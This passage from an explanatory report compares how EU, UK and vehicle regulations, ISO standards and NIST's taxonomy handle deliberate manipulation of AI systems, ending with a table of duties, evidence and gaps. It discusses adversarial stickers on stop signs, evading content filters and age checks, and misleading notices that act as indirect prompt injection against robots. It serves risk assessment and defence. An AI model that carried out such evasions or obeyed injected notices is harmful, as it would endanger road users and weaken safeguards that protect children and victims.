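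An independent auditor must check compliance every year, and the platform must publish the audit and its own risk assessment. Neither article sets a test method or a maximum attack success rate, so a platform could describe its work against fake accounts at length without measuring how many altered pictures get past its filter. An auditor should therefore ask for the results of a recent adaptive test.

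Some duties in the Act also apply to smaller platforms. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. They also can't rely on automated means alone to decide users' complaints about removals. Both rules help victims of false reporting, though the first does little against a campaign in which each account sends only one notice.

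### Duties under the UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act does not single out manipulation in this way. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content harmful to children. They must then take proportionate measures and keep written records. An assessor can include evasion because a filter that is easy to evade leaves more illegal content on the service. Ofcom's risk assessment guidance also treats product testing as useful evidence, particularly for services that need more than basic records.

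Ofcom's codes of practice strongly influence what companies test, because a service that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding duty. Ofcom's draft amendments on hash matching don't require a provider to count missed copies, so a provider could follow them and still not know how easily someone can evade its matching.

Under Ofcom's guidance, an age check counts as highly effective only if it is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Robustness includes working in real conditions, and Ofcom expects providers to act against workarounds that children can easily use and might reasonably try. Testing an age model only on clean photographs would not meet that expectation, so the assessor also needs the live-camera tests described earlier.

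### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

Most content filters fall outside this duty because content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Software that estimates age from faces is harder to classify because the list includes some systems that use biometric data to sort people by protected characteristics. An operator should get legal advice before assuming that an age check is exempt.

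Road vehicles are also mostly outside the EU AI Act, since the EU approves them under separate legislation. Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules about AI safety components. The Act treats drones that need aviation approval similarly.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

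For systems that do fall under Article 15, there is not yet a settled way to prove robustness. Before the Act became law, Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's research centre, listed measuring robustness as an open problem in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They propose judging a threat partly by its feasibility. They ask whether an analyst can reproduce a published attack from its description or code, and whether a malicious person could carry it out in real conditions.

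Wang and colleagues addressed both questions by testing traffic-sign stickers on real cars. But an analyst's failure to reproduce an attack is weak evidence of safety, because someone with more skill or time may succeed.

### Vehicle rules and deliberate trickery

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao's master's thesis, supported by the Dutch vehicle authority, finds that the regulation's coverage of attacks on sensors is limited. The regulation lists interference with sensors and short-range wireless systems as a threat, but the matching safeguard is security controls on systems with remote access, which would not protect against a sticker on a road sign. Carmakers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an assessor can include altered signs in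 the analysis, though a carmaker might object that a sticker is not a cyber threat.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example when low sun dazzles a camera or the software can't handle an unusual junction. It includes misuse a manufacturer could reasonably foresee but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of the vehicle's functions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of analysis to AI components, including their training data and the evidence that their outputs are safe enough.

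The next table applies the scope of each document to three manipulations. The entries are interpretations, and a regulator might disagree with them.

| Manipulation | UN Regulation 155 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a real stop sign | Only as another relevant risk | As a damaged sign, whoever damaged it | As an error by the sign model |
| Real cones with no roadworks | No clear place | As an unusual road layout | Hardly, because the model detects the cones correctly |
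| A misleading notice for a model that reads text | Only as another relevant risk | As unexpected text in view | As an unsafe output |

The cybersecurity and safety teams can therefore both fail to assess deliberate trickery. The cybersecurity team may see no intrusion, while the safety team may decide that an adversary is someone else's responsibility. Hamon and Junklewitz treat fooling sign recognition as a cybersecurity risk, so not all specialists class it as a safety hazard.

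The simplest remedy is to describe the hazard without the motive. "Cones surround the taxi and there are no roadworks" fits an ISO 21448 analysis, whether a prankster or a careless builder left them there. The assessor still has to estimate separately how often people will place cones deliberately. One named person should be responsible for every case that both teams could reject.

Gao finds similar gaps in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. An assessor should check for later amendments before relying on the thesis. The United States does not apply these UN regulations, so Regulation 155 would not have covered the taxis in Denver.

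### Using NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, gives assessors a common vocabulary for reports. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An assessor can use these categories to check a threat model for omissions and to make sure that "evasion" means the same thing in two test reports. The taxonomy also separates systems that predict or classify from those that generate content. It classes instructions hidden in outside material as indirect prompt injection, which is the right category for a notice that misleads a robot.

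The taxonomy is voluntary and has no pass mark. It classifies attacks on models, so it has no obvious place for a ring of real cones or a false copyright complaint. An assessor who used it as a complete checklist would miss some of the easiest ways to cause harm.

The last table lists the duties for each system and the evidence an assessor could reasonably offer. The standards in the last row may bind a company only through a contract or a regulator's requirement.

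| System | Duty | Evidence expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a very large platform in the EU | Assess intentional manipulation every year and reduce the risks | Threat model, adaptive tests, effects on harmless posts, independent audit | No required test or maximum success rate |
| Filter or image matching in the UK | Assess illegal content and take proportionate measures | Written risk assessment, reasons for the matching threshold, tests with altered copies | A service can follow the code without measuring missed copies |
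| Age check in the UK | Use a highly effective method where the Act requires one | Results by age and group, live tests of easy circumvention | No fixed limit on how many children may pass |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | Resist inputs designed to cause mistakes | Feasible attacks, test results, technical records | Leaves out most filters and applies to vehicles only indirectly; duties start in December 2027 |
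| Driverless taxi | Manage cybersecurity where Regulation 155 applies; analyse hazards under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Risk assessment, tests of the whole vehicle, a named person for shared cases | Deliberate use of real cones or people has no clear place |
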